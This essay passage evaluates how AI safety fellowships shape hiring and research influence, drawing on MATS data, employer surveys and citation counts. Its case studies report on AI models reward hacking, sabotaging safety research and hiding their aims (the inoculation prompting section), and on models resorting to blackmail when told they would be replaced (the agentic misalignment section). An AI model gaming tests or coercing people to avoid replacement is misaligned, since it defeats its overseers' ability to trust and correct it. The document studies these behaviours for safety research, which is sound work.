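Asking alumni gives more direct evidence of the project's effect, but it again has the problems of self-reporting. In the AI Safety Camp survey, 14 of 20 respondents had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of them believed it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs.

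A near-miss study could also measure publications. If fellows got more jobs than near-misses but published no more papers, the number of papers could not explain the difference, as with the Dutch winners, whose careers advanced without a jump in publications. Fellows will probably do better on both, though, and then the study could not show whether the papers led to the jobs. Suppose admission raises the share of people with a paper by 40 percentage points and the share with a job by 15. If the papers accounted for the whole increase in jobs, each additional paper raised its author's chance of a job by 37.5 points (15 ÷ 0.4). But the study would produce the same numbers if employers relied entirely on mentors' references and the papers added nothing.

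## What gets a fellow hired

A hiring manager considering a former fellow can read her paper, ask her mentor about her, rely on the program's reputation, or test her skills. Placement records don't show which of these led to a job. The evidence on that comes from employers and alumni, who have said what they think mattered, and from MATS's data on how well different signals predict a fellow's work.

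### What employers say

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS ranked direct collaboration and trusted references above publications. They saw little value in ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An employer can't tell whether a professor writes such a letter for one student in fifty or for all of them, but it can judge this better for a safety researcher whose earlier recommendations it has followed. Organizations therefore liked the idea of a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering speed, communication, independence and research taste (judgment about which questions are worth pursuing).

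Readers of a paper learn little about most of these qualities. They see the experiment that worked, but not how long it took or how many bad ideas the mentor had to talk the fellow out of. Some organizations wanted four-week work trials, which are even harder to reconcile with the paper form of the audition model. Few people could finish a paper in four weeks, so an employer who asks for such a trial must expect to learn enough by watching the candidate work.

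Nanda already uses a similar trial to choose his fellows. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how he took 30 people through a month of remote training that ended with a short research project. Ten of them went on to the main program. Even this trial included some teaching, so it was not purely a test.

MATS has a stake in the answer, chose the interviewees, and ended the report with a request for donations. But its stake mainly affects Teichman's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. MATS has little reason to play down papers, since its fellows leave with papers as well as references. It has even less reason to promote four-week trials, which could compete with its own 12-week program.

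Another weakness is that managers may misjudge why they hired someone. A manager who hires a candidate after calling a trusted colleague will remember the call, but may have first noticed the candidate because of a paper.

In other surveys, employers give more weight to visible work. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run organizations in the field answered questions about hiring. They strongly urged job seekers to publish what they do, whether research, blog posts, videos or useful software, because employers need to know that a candidate can do the work.

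This advice was for a general audience, most of whom have no well-known mentor to vouch for them, and it covered operations and policy jobs too. Public work could be the best evidence a stranger can offer and still count for less than a trusted reference. But if a good blog post is enough to get an employer's attention, some people could get that attention without a fellowship.

BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people with a strong track record, either from years of professional experience or from "a few impressive projects". For research leads, that included publications and collaborations. These jobs are more senior than the ones most fellows apply for. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* ends by recommending BlueDot's own course as a strong signal of motivation, so BlueDot, like MATS, has found that employers value something it offers.

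### What employers do

Anthropic's hiring is better evidence for the observation form than anything managers say in interviews. The company tells fellowship applicants that they don't need published papers and that it cares much more about their ability to carry out research than about credentials. In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows had received full-time offers, and that strong performance during the program may indicate a good fit with the company.

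Anthropic also once advertised for someone to run the fellowship, which then lasted two months, with up to four more for fellows who made good progress. In the advertisement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program Lead, Alignment Science*, the company wrote that most of the Alignment Science team's recent hires had come from collaborations through this and similar programs.

The same collaborations had produced most of the team's papers, so the new hires may well have had impressive papers too, but many of their future colleagues had also watched them do the work.

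Some MATS mentors have also hired their own fellows, and they don't need the paper or a reference to do so. Rocket and colleagues thought that fewer mentors had hired their fellows immediately after the winter 2023–24 program than after the previous one, which might explain why more fellows were worried about funding.

Both kinds of signal matter less outside research. Teichman heard that frontier developers use their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for many of the jobs putting safety techniques into products. For policy jobs, employers wanted direct government experience and valued a placement in a congressional office or agency far more than a policy project done in isolation. The audition model therefore fits technical research best, which was the main subject of his interviews.

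### Papers and references at different stages

Employers use different evidence at different stages of hiring. According to *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, the biggest filter is the résumé screen. A paper or a well-known program can help an applicant pass it, before anyone has called the mentor.

Consider an applicant with a 10% chance of passing the résumé screen and, if she passes, a 10% chance of an offer. A paper raises the first chance to 40%, and a strong reference raises the second to 30%. Her overall chance of an offer is then:

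| | Without a strong reference | With a strong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Without a paper | 1% | 3% |
| With a paper | 4% | 12% |

The paper raises her chance of being hired by 3 percentage points without the reference and by 9 with it. Each makes the other more valuable, so there is no single answer to which one got her the job. Employers could truthfully say that references decide whom they hire, even though most applicants without papers are rejected before anyone asks for a reference.

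Mentors can change this by making introductions. If a mentor's recommendation gets a fellow past the résumé screen, she may hardly need the paper.

### What fellows and alumni credit

Many fellows believe papers matter. At the end of the summer 2023 program, MATS found that 75% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety. After the next program the share was still over 60%, and no other obstacle was as common. One fellow listed "getting past the resume screen in research labs", and another mentioned letters of recommendation and connections with senior researchers.

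The number of fellows worried about their publication record rose during the summer program and fell during the winter one. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the winter fellows had focused more on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. So the belief that employers want papers may influence what fellows work on, whether or not it is correct.

Alumni give a different answer. In a 2024 MATS survey, more of them credited skills (49%) than career capital that employers could easily recognize (38%). That career capital could be a paper, a reference or just the MATS name.

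In the 2025 survey, respondents mentioned skill 32 times and a stronger résumé 30 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. MATS wrongly ranks skill below both the résumé and connections in its written summary, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the mistake.

These answers can't establish which signal employers used, because alumni didn't see how employers compared candidates. The answers also overlap. A fellow who becomes a better programmer may write a better paper, which improves her résumé and earns her a warmer reference, so she could truthfully choose all of these benefits. Alumni may also prefer to believe that employers chose them for their ability.

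Fellows' ratings of their own abilities suggest that they do learn something. Over the winter 2023–24 program, the average self-rating rose by about 1.5 points out of 10 for technical skill and 1.4 for research taste. On the technical scale, 5 meant an average researcher in the area and 10 meant world class, so a gain of 1.5 points in a few months would be considerable. But fellows may have rated their progress generously because they had enjoyed the program. Employers would also need evidence of the improvement, which a paper or a reference could provide.

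### What mentors expected

The mentors thought that 77% of the winter 2023–24 fellows (43 of 56) could write a first-author paper for a top conference and that 41% (23) could get an offer from a developer's safety team, both in the following year. So in their view, at least 20 fellows could write such a paper but probably couldn't get such an offer.

If a top paper were enough to get a job at a frontier developer, the two numbers should be closer. These mentors seem to have thought the companies wanted something more, perhaps stronger engineering skills. But the gap could also exist because the companies had too few openings for everyone who was good enough, or because fellows who needed most of the year to get a paper accepted had little time left to benefit from it. The question covered only safety teams at the developers, and some of the 20 might have found it easier to get hired by a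 nonprofit.

### Tests, applications and references as predictors

A signal that employers rely on may not identify the best researchers. MATS can partly check this because it has both the applications and the ratings that mentors later gave the applicants it accepted.

Applicants to three cohorts took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and mentors' ratings. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 50% would mean the test didn't predict admission. The third column gives the correlation between test scores and later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

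| Cohort | Successful applicant had the higher score | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

The test helped predict who got in, but not which fellows mentors would rate highly. In the combined cohorts, the correlation between test scores and mentor ratings was about −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.05, so any positive relationship among admitted fellows is probably very small.

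Coding ability may still matter for research. Reviewers could see the scores, so applicants with low scores probably needed some other strength to get in, and that alone can hide a real benefit of coding skill. The test may also have been too easy to separate strong programmers. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants who took the test.

The result is still a reason for caution in hiring, because employers whose tests work like this one could reject people whom a mentor would recommend and learn little about the candidates who pass. One fellow called coding interviews "a major blocker" because he or she hadn't spent three months practicing for them.

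Other application data did only slightly better. MATS could use them to explain just 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, and the summary of *MATS fellow selection* puts the maximum even lower, at about 25%.

The 34% for the summer 2025 cohort is certainly too high, because a statistical model with many features and few people will fit some patterns that are due to chance. The model used nine features for 67 fellows, and nine columns of random numbers would appear to explain about 14% of the variation in a group that size. The usual correction reduces the 34% to about 23%, and the 26% for the following cohort to about 12%.

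MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors choosing the summer 2026 cohort ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, but only 7.2% of the others. The gap was smaller for every other type of referee. Applicants with a referee at a safety organization may have had more safety experience, and mentors may have valued that experience more than the reference.

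These referees were a weaker guide to how well fellows did. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers the winter 2026 cohort. On average, 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organization were rated 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for 54 fellows without one. A gap that small could be due to chance. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee also didn't improve on predictions from reviewers' scores. But MATS looked only at where the referees worked, not at what they wrote. Employers told Teichman that they valued the judgment of particular people, which this comparison can't test.

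### When readers and observers disagree

*MATS fellow selection* reports that MATS found a weak correlation between mentors' ratings and the scores that separate reviewers gave to fellows' research plans, and that the correlation had fallen over time. This suggests that an employer who calls the mentor may get a different answer from one who only reads what the fellow has written. It isn't a direct test of the two forms of the audition model, though, because a research plan is much less informative than a finished paper.

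MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives another example. In summer 2026, 23 people whom Nanda had already trained applied to MATS through the regular process. Nine scored high enough on their written applications to advance, and 14 did not. Mentors still ranked almost the same share of each group, five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%).

MATS thought some of the eight might have got through Nanda's own selection process. If so, Nanda had seen them work and wanted them, even though they would have been rejected on their application scores. He may have spotted ability that the scores didn't reflect, or he may have favored people he knew. Their later work would help show which, but they had only just started.

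MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that the application score also failed to predict results on a take-home test. Most of the 87 people who took the test had done well on their applications, so the relationship would probably be stronger among all applicants. Similarly, résumés don't help employers much in choosing among candidates who all have excellent ones.

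### How far to trust a mentor's rating

All these comparisons treat the mentor's rating as the correct answer. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on four scales: skill in their area, how well they carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings, compared with about 25% if the scales were unrelated.

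A mentor who rates a fellow highly on one scale tends to rate them highly on the others too. Good researchers may be good at most of what the scales measure. MATS calls this pattern a halo effect, where a general impression influences every rating. A likeable fellow who works hard might then get a high mark for knowledge that the mentor has never properly tested.

Employers want structured evaluations, but a form with separate marks for speed, taste, communication and independence may be little more informative than a single grade, because the mentor may base all four marks on one overall opinion. Specific examples would probably help more, such as an account of how a fellow noticed a flaw in her own experiment and redesigned it without help.

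Mentors also use the scale differently. In an online discussion of an earlier program, a MATS mentor said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Other mentors were less strict, since 46% of the fellows under discussion had received a 9 or 10. An 8 could be high praise from one mentor and a polite warning from another. Employers who know the mentor can allow for this, which may be why they care so much about who wrote the reference.

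MATS has not published a comparison of mentors' ratings with fellows' later job performance. Employers may well be right to trust mentors, but that trust rests on the employers' own experience.

### An experiment with public evaluations

An evaluation can help someone's career even if nobody has any use for the work it describes. The cleanest evidence comes from outside AI safety. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) reported a randomized experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace where employers hired freelancers. Pallais invited people to apply for a ten-hour data-entry job, and 3,767 applied asking for $3 an hour or less.

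She then hired 952 of them at random and divided them into two groups of 476. Everyone who did the job got a score from one to five for speed, accuracy, punctuality and following instructions. In one group, workers who scored at least three also got a short positive comment of the usual kind, which told other employers very little. In the other group, workers who scored at least four got the same comment plus details of their performance. She did not hire or evaluate the remaining 2,815 applicants.

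The workers did not know about the detailed comments until Pallais posted them, so the comments can't have made anyone work harder. Both groups did the same task under the same conditions, and Pallais scored them the same way. Any difference in their later careers must therefore come from what other employers could read about them.

Pallais tracked the workers' employment and earnings after the experiment. Getting the job substantially improved their later employment, and detailed evaluations improved it further. The effect of getting the job combines experience, a rating and a comment, while the additional gain from detailed evaluations isolates the effect of the information. About 18% of the people she hired never returned the file or logged any hours, so they received no rating. She kept them in the comparison, so the benefit to those who did the work was probably larger than the average.

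The experiment also suggests why employers might try out too few beginners unless those workers can compensate them. The first employer pays to find out whether an inexperienced worker is any good, but if the evaluation is public, other employers can use it for free. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the market were greater than its cost.

AI safety organizations may have a similar problem. A senior researcher can spend three months supervising a beginner and lose her to another organization soon afterwards. A fellowship spreads the burden, because a funder pays the stipend and several employers can benefit from what the mentor learns about the fellow.

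But the comparison has limits. Research takes longer to judge than data entry, and fellows may improve a great deal while they do it, whereas ten hours of data entry teaches people very little. The evaluations on oDesk were public and factual, while a mentor's reference is usually private and partly a matter of opinion. The experiment shows that information about a worker can help their career separately from the work itself, but not how much of a fellow's success comes from such information.

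### How to separate the signals

The simplest new evidence would be the dates of job offers. A paper can't have caused an offer made before the employer could have seen even a draft. If 50 of 80 hired alumni received their offers that early, papers could have helped at most the other 30.

Fellows who apply for jobs straight after the main program often have no publication, only a draft or a poster. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 87 people from the winter 2026 cohort, only 12 of whom had published anything after about six months. Of the 33 people whose last phase was the summer 2024 extension, 31 had a publication, but they had had much longer to finish one.

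The 2025 alumni survey's employment figures are too unreliable to show that many fellows were hired without a publication. Of the 33 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort, about 12 had published something, and 32 supposedly worked at an AI safety organization. If those figures were right, at least 20 would have had a job and no publication.

Anthropic could answer the question for its own fellows, because it knows when it decided on each offer and when each paper appeared. Its published percentages aren't enough, because if 65% of a group have published and 35% have joined the company, it's possible that everyone who joined has a paper or that none of them do.

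Even exact dates would leave some doubt about what got a fellow hired. An early offer rules out the finished paper as the reason, but the employer might have relied on the mentor's opinion, the program's name or an interview. Fellows who get early offers are also likely to be stronger than the rest, and might have got jobs quickly without the program.

Placement records would be more useful if they showed whether each fellow joined her mentor's organization, another employer that knew the mentor, or one with no connection. Fellows should do best where people know and trust the mentor if employers rely mainly on observation, but almost as well elsewhere if employers respond mainly to papers or skills. The comparison would have to allow for research interests, since a fellow who studies deception in language models will naturally apply to the company where her mentor studies it.

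Chance events during projects could help distinguish the effect of a fellow's paper on hiring from the effect of her mentor's reference. Sometimes another team publishes the same result first, which makes the paper less impressive but doesn't change what her mentor saw. Other times the mentor leaves the field and becomes hard to reach, while the paper remains available to any employer. A few dozen examples of each, from several programs, would be more informative than another survey asking alumni what helped them.

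Fellows could also usefully be compared with applicants who were offered a place and declined it. These applicants impressed a mentor enough to get in, and can say so on their résumés, but they have no fellowship paper, no training from the program and no reference based on months of work. If they did as well as fellows 18 months later, the project would seem to have added little. But some people decline because they already have a good job, so the fairest comparison would use those who declined for family or visa reasons, though there may be few of them.

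Programs could also copy Pallais's experiment. MATS could ask every mentor for a detailed evaluation, then let a randomly chosen half of the fellows send theirs to employers during the first three months of their job search. The other half would use a shorter version for those three months. With 60 fellows in each group, and 60% of those with the short version finding jobs, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 23 percentage points. Some fellows would object to the delay, and mentors might undermine the experiment by phoning employers.

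Employers could avoid both problems by running the test suggested earlier on old applications, assessing candidates with and without the paper or the reference. They should include candidates with both and with neither, because a paper may help much more when a strong reference accompanies it. The managers would have to assess the applications without names, and in a field this small some would still recognize the papers.

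## How to tell a paper's direct influence from its career value

Even if every fellow got her job because of her paper, the findings could still be worth more than the job. To compare the two, someone has to find out who used the paper and what they would have done without it. If a company would have developed the same method three months later, the paper's direct influence on that company is that it could use the method three months earlier, however important the method is.

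### Evidence that someone used a paper

The table ranks four kinds of evidence, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another paper cites it | Other researchers knew about it | Whether they used it |
| Other researchers repeat the experiment or reuse the code | Someone tried the method | Whether it changed anything outside research |
| A developer uses it to test models | The developer thinks the test is informative | Whether the results change the models |
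| A developer says it uses the method in training or safeguards | The method affects models that people use | How much it helps, and whether the developer needed the paper |

A citation can be a brief acknowledgment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, a way to stop models from picking up bad habits in training, and cites the two papers that named it. It then tests a different method of its own. The two methods share an idea, so the earlier papers may have influenced this one, but it didn't use inoculation prompting.

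*Countdown-Code* (2026) took a sentence from one of the inoculation papers and added it to the instructions in its own training runs. Two small models cheated on nearly every task with the sentence and almost never without it. This reuse is much better evidence of influence than a citation, but it shows only that the inoculation paper helped other researchers.

Anthropic's account of its fellows' work includes an example of the strongest kind. It describes a method for responding to new jailbreaks that blocks whole classes of dangerous attacks after the developer has seen only a handful of them. Anthropic calls this method a key component of its safeguards. It said so in a call for fellowship applications, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example, but it is also one of the few parties that could know what its safeguards contain.

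This ranking orders work by how sure we can be that someone used it and how close that use is to a finished product, not by how much good it did. Anthropic fellows also released open-source software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. If hundreds of researchers save time with it, it could be worth more than a method that one company uses in a single training run.

### Why citation counts mislead

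MATS tracks its alumni's publications and citations. The table combines each main program with its extension, and the last column is a weighted average of the two.

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Fellows with a publication | Average citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 (65%) | about 44 |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76%) | about 35 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 (77%) | about 16 |
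| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59%) | about 7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 (14%) | about 2 |

Later fellows look far less influential, but as MATS points out, they have had less time to publish. Other researchers then need time to read a paper and to do and publish work that cites it.

Among the summer 2024 fellows, 26 of the 42 who left after the main program had published something, compared with 31 of the 33 who took the extension. The difference may reflect the extra time and support that came with the extension, but also how MATS selected the fellows who stayed.

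An average is a poor guide to the typical fellow or paper. Most of the winter 2026 fellows had no publication, so the typical fellow had no citations. Citations are also uneven across the roughly 215 publications on MATS's application page. Their h-index of 59 means that all but 59 of them have 59 citations or fewer. So nearly three quarters are well below the average of 79, and a smaller number of heavily cited ones pull it up.

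A single paper can greatly raise an organization's average citation count. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted citations of generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The 64 OpenAI papers in their data averaged 278 citations. They noted that the data seemed to lack one famous OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise the company's average to roughly 470.

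Citations also depend on where the authors work. Strauss and colleagues found an average of 22 citations per paper at six leading US universities, 78 at five large AI companies, and 131 at Anthropic. After they adjusted for topic, a company paper still had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1–2% or less for a university paper. Companies may do better research, and their staff can study models that nobody else can examine. But researchers may also read a paper sooner because a famous company published it.

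Direct influence is hard to separate from career value because an author's connections and later jobs can affect how widely a paper is read and cited. A fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic may attract readers who would have ignored the same paper from an unknown group. MATS also tracks publications after the program, which may include papers that alumni wrote in later jobs. If a fellow joins Anthropic and her next three papers are widely cited, her record will look like evidence that people use fellowship research, even though some of those citations resulted from her getting the job.

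Citation counts can miss influence too. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published work on alignment during or since the program, most commonly as posts on the online forum LessWrong (45%). Researchers at AI companies read the forum, but someone who gets an idea from a post may never cite it formally.

### Three questions about how a method spread

Suppose a developer uses a method from a fellowship paper and also employs the fellow. It may have learned the method from the paper, or she may have brought it with her. Three questions can help to tell these apart:

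1. Did the developer start using the method before it hired the author?
2. Do organizations that never hired the author use it?
3. Do people use papers by authors who didn't get safety jobs as often as papers by authors who did?

If a developer used a paper's method before hiring the fellow who wrote it, the hire can't explain the use. This sequence is quite possible, because frontier developers use their own engineers for many jobs that involve putting safety techniques into products, as Teichman heard in his interviews. But the fellow's mentor could also have brought the method into the company. In a program like Anthropic's, the mentor already works there and knows the results months before the paper is public.

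Use by other organizations is better evidence of the paper's direct influence, as long as the mentor doesn't work there either, because their staff had to learn the method from something public, such as the paper, its code or a talk. A lack of outside use is harder to interpret, because only a few companies train frontier models, so a method for training them has few possible users, and those companies don't publish everything they do. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that the amount of published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

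Comparing authors with and without jobs requires a large set of papers, including little-known ones, and the results are easy to misread.

### One result with several explanations

Suppose a program produces 100 papers, each by a different fellow. Two years later, an evaluator checks whether each fellow has a safety job and whether anyone else has used their paper.

| | Others used the paper | Nobody used it | Share used |
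|---|---|---|---|
| Author has a safety job (60) | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| Author has no safety job (40) | 4 | 36 | 10% |

People used papers by authors with safety jobs three times as often as other papers. This difference could have at least three explanations, so it doesn't establish that research has little effect unless its author gets hired, as a supporter of the audition model might conclude.

The papers may differ in quality. Suppose 55 are strong and 45 are weak, and other people use 40% of the strong papers and none of the weak ones, whether or not the author has a job. Employers also prefer people who wrote strong papers, and hire 45 of them along with 15 who wrote weak ones. Then others use 18 of the 60 papers whose authors have jobs (40% of 45) and 4 of the other 40 (40% of 10), even though getting hired has no effect on whether anyone uses a paper.

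Or the papers may all be equally good, and some authors may take their methods to new employers. Outsiders use 10% of the papers, six by authors with jobs and four by authors without. New employers use the methods of another 12 authors, but only because those authors are there to make them work. The totals are again 18 and 4, but now most of the use depends on the author being hired.

Finally, an author may get a job partly because other people use her paper. Of the 22 authors whose papers had users, 18 have jobs (82%), compared with 42 of the other 78 (54%). An employer may have noticed a candidate because other teams were already using her software. In that case, her paper's direct influence contributed to its career value.

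More detailed records could distinguish these explanations. The evaluator could recalculate the shares without counting use by an author's own employer. If authors had brought their methods to their new jobs, the share for those with jobs would fall to 10%, the same as for everyone else. If the difference came from quality and most users were other organizations, that share would stay close to 30%. Dates would show whether people used a paper before its author received an offer. If reviewers graded the papers without knowing who wrote them or what the authors went on to do, the evaluator could compare papers of similar quality.

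In the earlier value formula, the 12 methods that depend on their authors count toward the value of the hire, while outside use counts as direct influence. So the second version supports the importance of hiring much more than the first, although the table is identical. A real table would also be imprecise, because with only 100 papers, the 20-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

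### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting is a good case for these questions because fellows helped develop it, a frontier developer says it uses the technique, and the record of who worked on it is unusually clear.

The method addresses a problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Those examples may teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. For example, a dataset might contain a request for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with a single test that checks whether the function returns 2 for 10. The dataset's solution simply returns 2 for every number. This is an example of reward hacking, because the solution passes the test without solving the problem. A model trained on thousands of such solutions will learn to cheat as well as to write code.

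Fixing the examples can be expensive. With inoculation prompting, developers instead keep the cheating solutions and add an instruction to the requests, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", then train the model as usual. When people use the finished model without that instruction, it cheats much less.

Asking for the behavior the developer wants to avoid probably works because training changes a model most when the examples differ from what it already predicts. If the request asks for cheating, a cheating answer is predictable, so training does less to make the model cheat in general. The model can instead learn to cheat when people ask for it.

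Two groups published the idea in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. To demonstrate it, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" attached to the Spanish half. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

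The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), worked on problems closer to those that developers face. They trained models on data that taught them to cheat on coding tests, rely on a misleading clue when judging restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers, or write abusive replies. In each case, the right instruction reduced the bad behavior while the model kept most of the useful skill. When all the coding examples were cheats, two of the four instructions tried produced a model that wrote correct solutions more often than before training.

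The exact wording can matter a great deal. In the experiment on agreeing with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues also found that a single word could make a large difference. A developer might therefore benefit from being able to ask an author which versions failed. But the *Countdown-Code* researchers got the method to work by copying one sentence, so an author's help isn't always necessary.

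Later results for the method are more mixed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested several versions of it on three of the tasks that Wichers and colleagues had used. The figures below are for a version that also mixes in clean examples. The harassment score runs from 0 to 100.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Ordinary training | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding problems | Qwen | 96% | 5% |
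| Cheating on coding problems | OLMo | 87% | 6% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | Qwen | 30% | 18% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | OLMo | 15% | 15% |
| Harassment score | Qwen | 25 | 18 |
| Harassment score | OLMo | 9 | 20 |

The coding result is very strong, but inoculation made no difference to how often OLMo agreed with wrong answers, and OLMo's replies became more abusive. The inoculated Qwen model also cheated on 76% of coding problems when given the cheating instruction again, compared with about 32% for the original model given the same instruction. Africa was also an author of the paper by Tan and colleagues, so these tests are not fully independent, although someone with a stake in the method had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

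*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, posted in January 2026 by a co-author of the original research, reports a further limit. None of the instructions the researchers tried on a more realistic set of cheating examples cleanly reduced the wider bad behavior that the examples caused. They had hoped to include those results in the paper but did not, so readers of the October papers saw a somewhat more favorable picture than the authors had.

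### What brought the method to Anthropic

In November 2025, the month after the two papers appeared, Anthropic published its own experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. When the researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and hide its aims. When they added a line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other bad behavior fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat.

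Anthropic recommended a mild version of the instruction to other developers and said it had already started using the technique in training Claude. Africa and Holmes, citing the company's later risk reports, write that it used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This kind of evidence ranks highest, and it covers more than one model, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic got the idea from the fellows' paper.

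Eleven people wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues, including two Anthropic fellows, five MATS fellows, and two Anthropic researchers, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks. Anthropic therefore didn't have to hire a fellow or wait for the paper to learn the method. The short interval also suggests that Anthropic's experiments were under way before October, since training and testing the models must have taken a while.

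The other October paper lists authors from University College London, McGill University, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. It doesn't describe any of them as a MATS or Anthropic fellow. According to the groups' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they discovered the overlap too late to merge their projects, but agreed on a shared release date and a shared name, which came from Tan's group. Tan and colleagues thanked Marks for feedback, so at least one Anthropic researcher knew about both projects before they became public.

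This makes each paper's direct influence smaller than the method's. Without the fellows' paper, researchers would still have read about inoculation prompting on the same day, under the same name. They would have lost its advice on choosing an instruction and its evidence that models keep their coding skills. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best brought out a bad habit before training usually worked best against it, so a developer can compare candidates without training a model for each one. That was a useful addition, but it is only part of what Anthropic adopted.

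Part of the idea goes back to early 2025, when a group that included Tan found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The effect disappeared when the insecure code was requested for teaching purposes, which Tan and colleagues later explained as a form of inoculation. Another team had steered a model's internal activity toward a bad trait during training so that the model would show less of the trait afterwards. Ariana Azarbal, one of the MATS fellows on the Wichers paper, led separate work that applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. That work is closer to Anthropic's use than anything in the two October papers, which covered only fine-tuning on fixed examples.

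Anthropic's researchers most likely learned about the method by working with fellows and following related research, then adapted it themselves. The finished paper may have played only a small part. Still, this counts against the audition model, because Anthropic could use the fellows' findings whether or not it later hired them.

The paper probably mattered more to people outside Anthropic. *Countdown-Code* took its sentence from Wichers and colleagues. But credit can quickly move to a better-known source. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also used inoculation prompting, but copied its instructions from Anthropic's November paper. The Decoder's news report on the November research, *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage*, describes the method as one that Anthropic developed. Counting only the uses credited to the fellows would therefore underestimate how far their work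 had spread.

Neither October paper lists OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an author's employer. If one of those companies said it trained its models this way, that would be much stronger evidence that the published research can persuade a developer that has no mentor on its staff. The company would still have to say whether it was following the October papers or Anthropic's later one.

### Agentic misalignment and Claude's safety training

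In another project, Anthropic fellows tested 16 frontier models by placing them in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Some received information that they were about to be replaced, or that the company's plans conflicted with their goals. Models from several developers then did harmful things, including blackmail. Anthropic calls this behavior agentic misalignment.

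In May 2026, the company described what it had done about the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversation without tools, so the model had not learned how to behave when it could act by itself. In the fictional company, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

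They first tried the most direct solution, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. Its rate of harmful behavior, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

They then trained the model on quite different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, and achieved the same result with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. In another experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say that lessons from this research shaped most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

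The fellows deserve only part of the credit for these improvements. They demonstrated the problem and provided a way to measure it, but other researchers designed the new training data and ran the experiments. The fellows' work was valuable because it let Anthropic compare solutions. For example, training on near copies of the test lowered the blackmail rate without improving the model's behavior in a broader assessment, so Anthropic had to look for methods that worked in situations unlike the test.

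Anthropic may also have found the problem without the fellows. Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment it assessed during training, and in May it published a detailed assessment in the models' *System Card* (2025), a report on their safety tests. Kutasov and colleagues write that this in-house work revealed several problems, including agentic misalignment, and made the need for better safety training clear.

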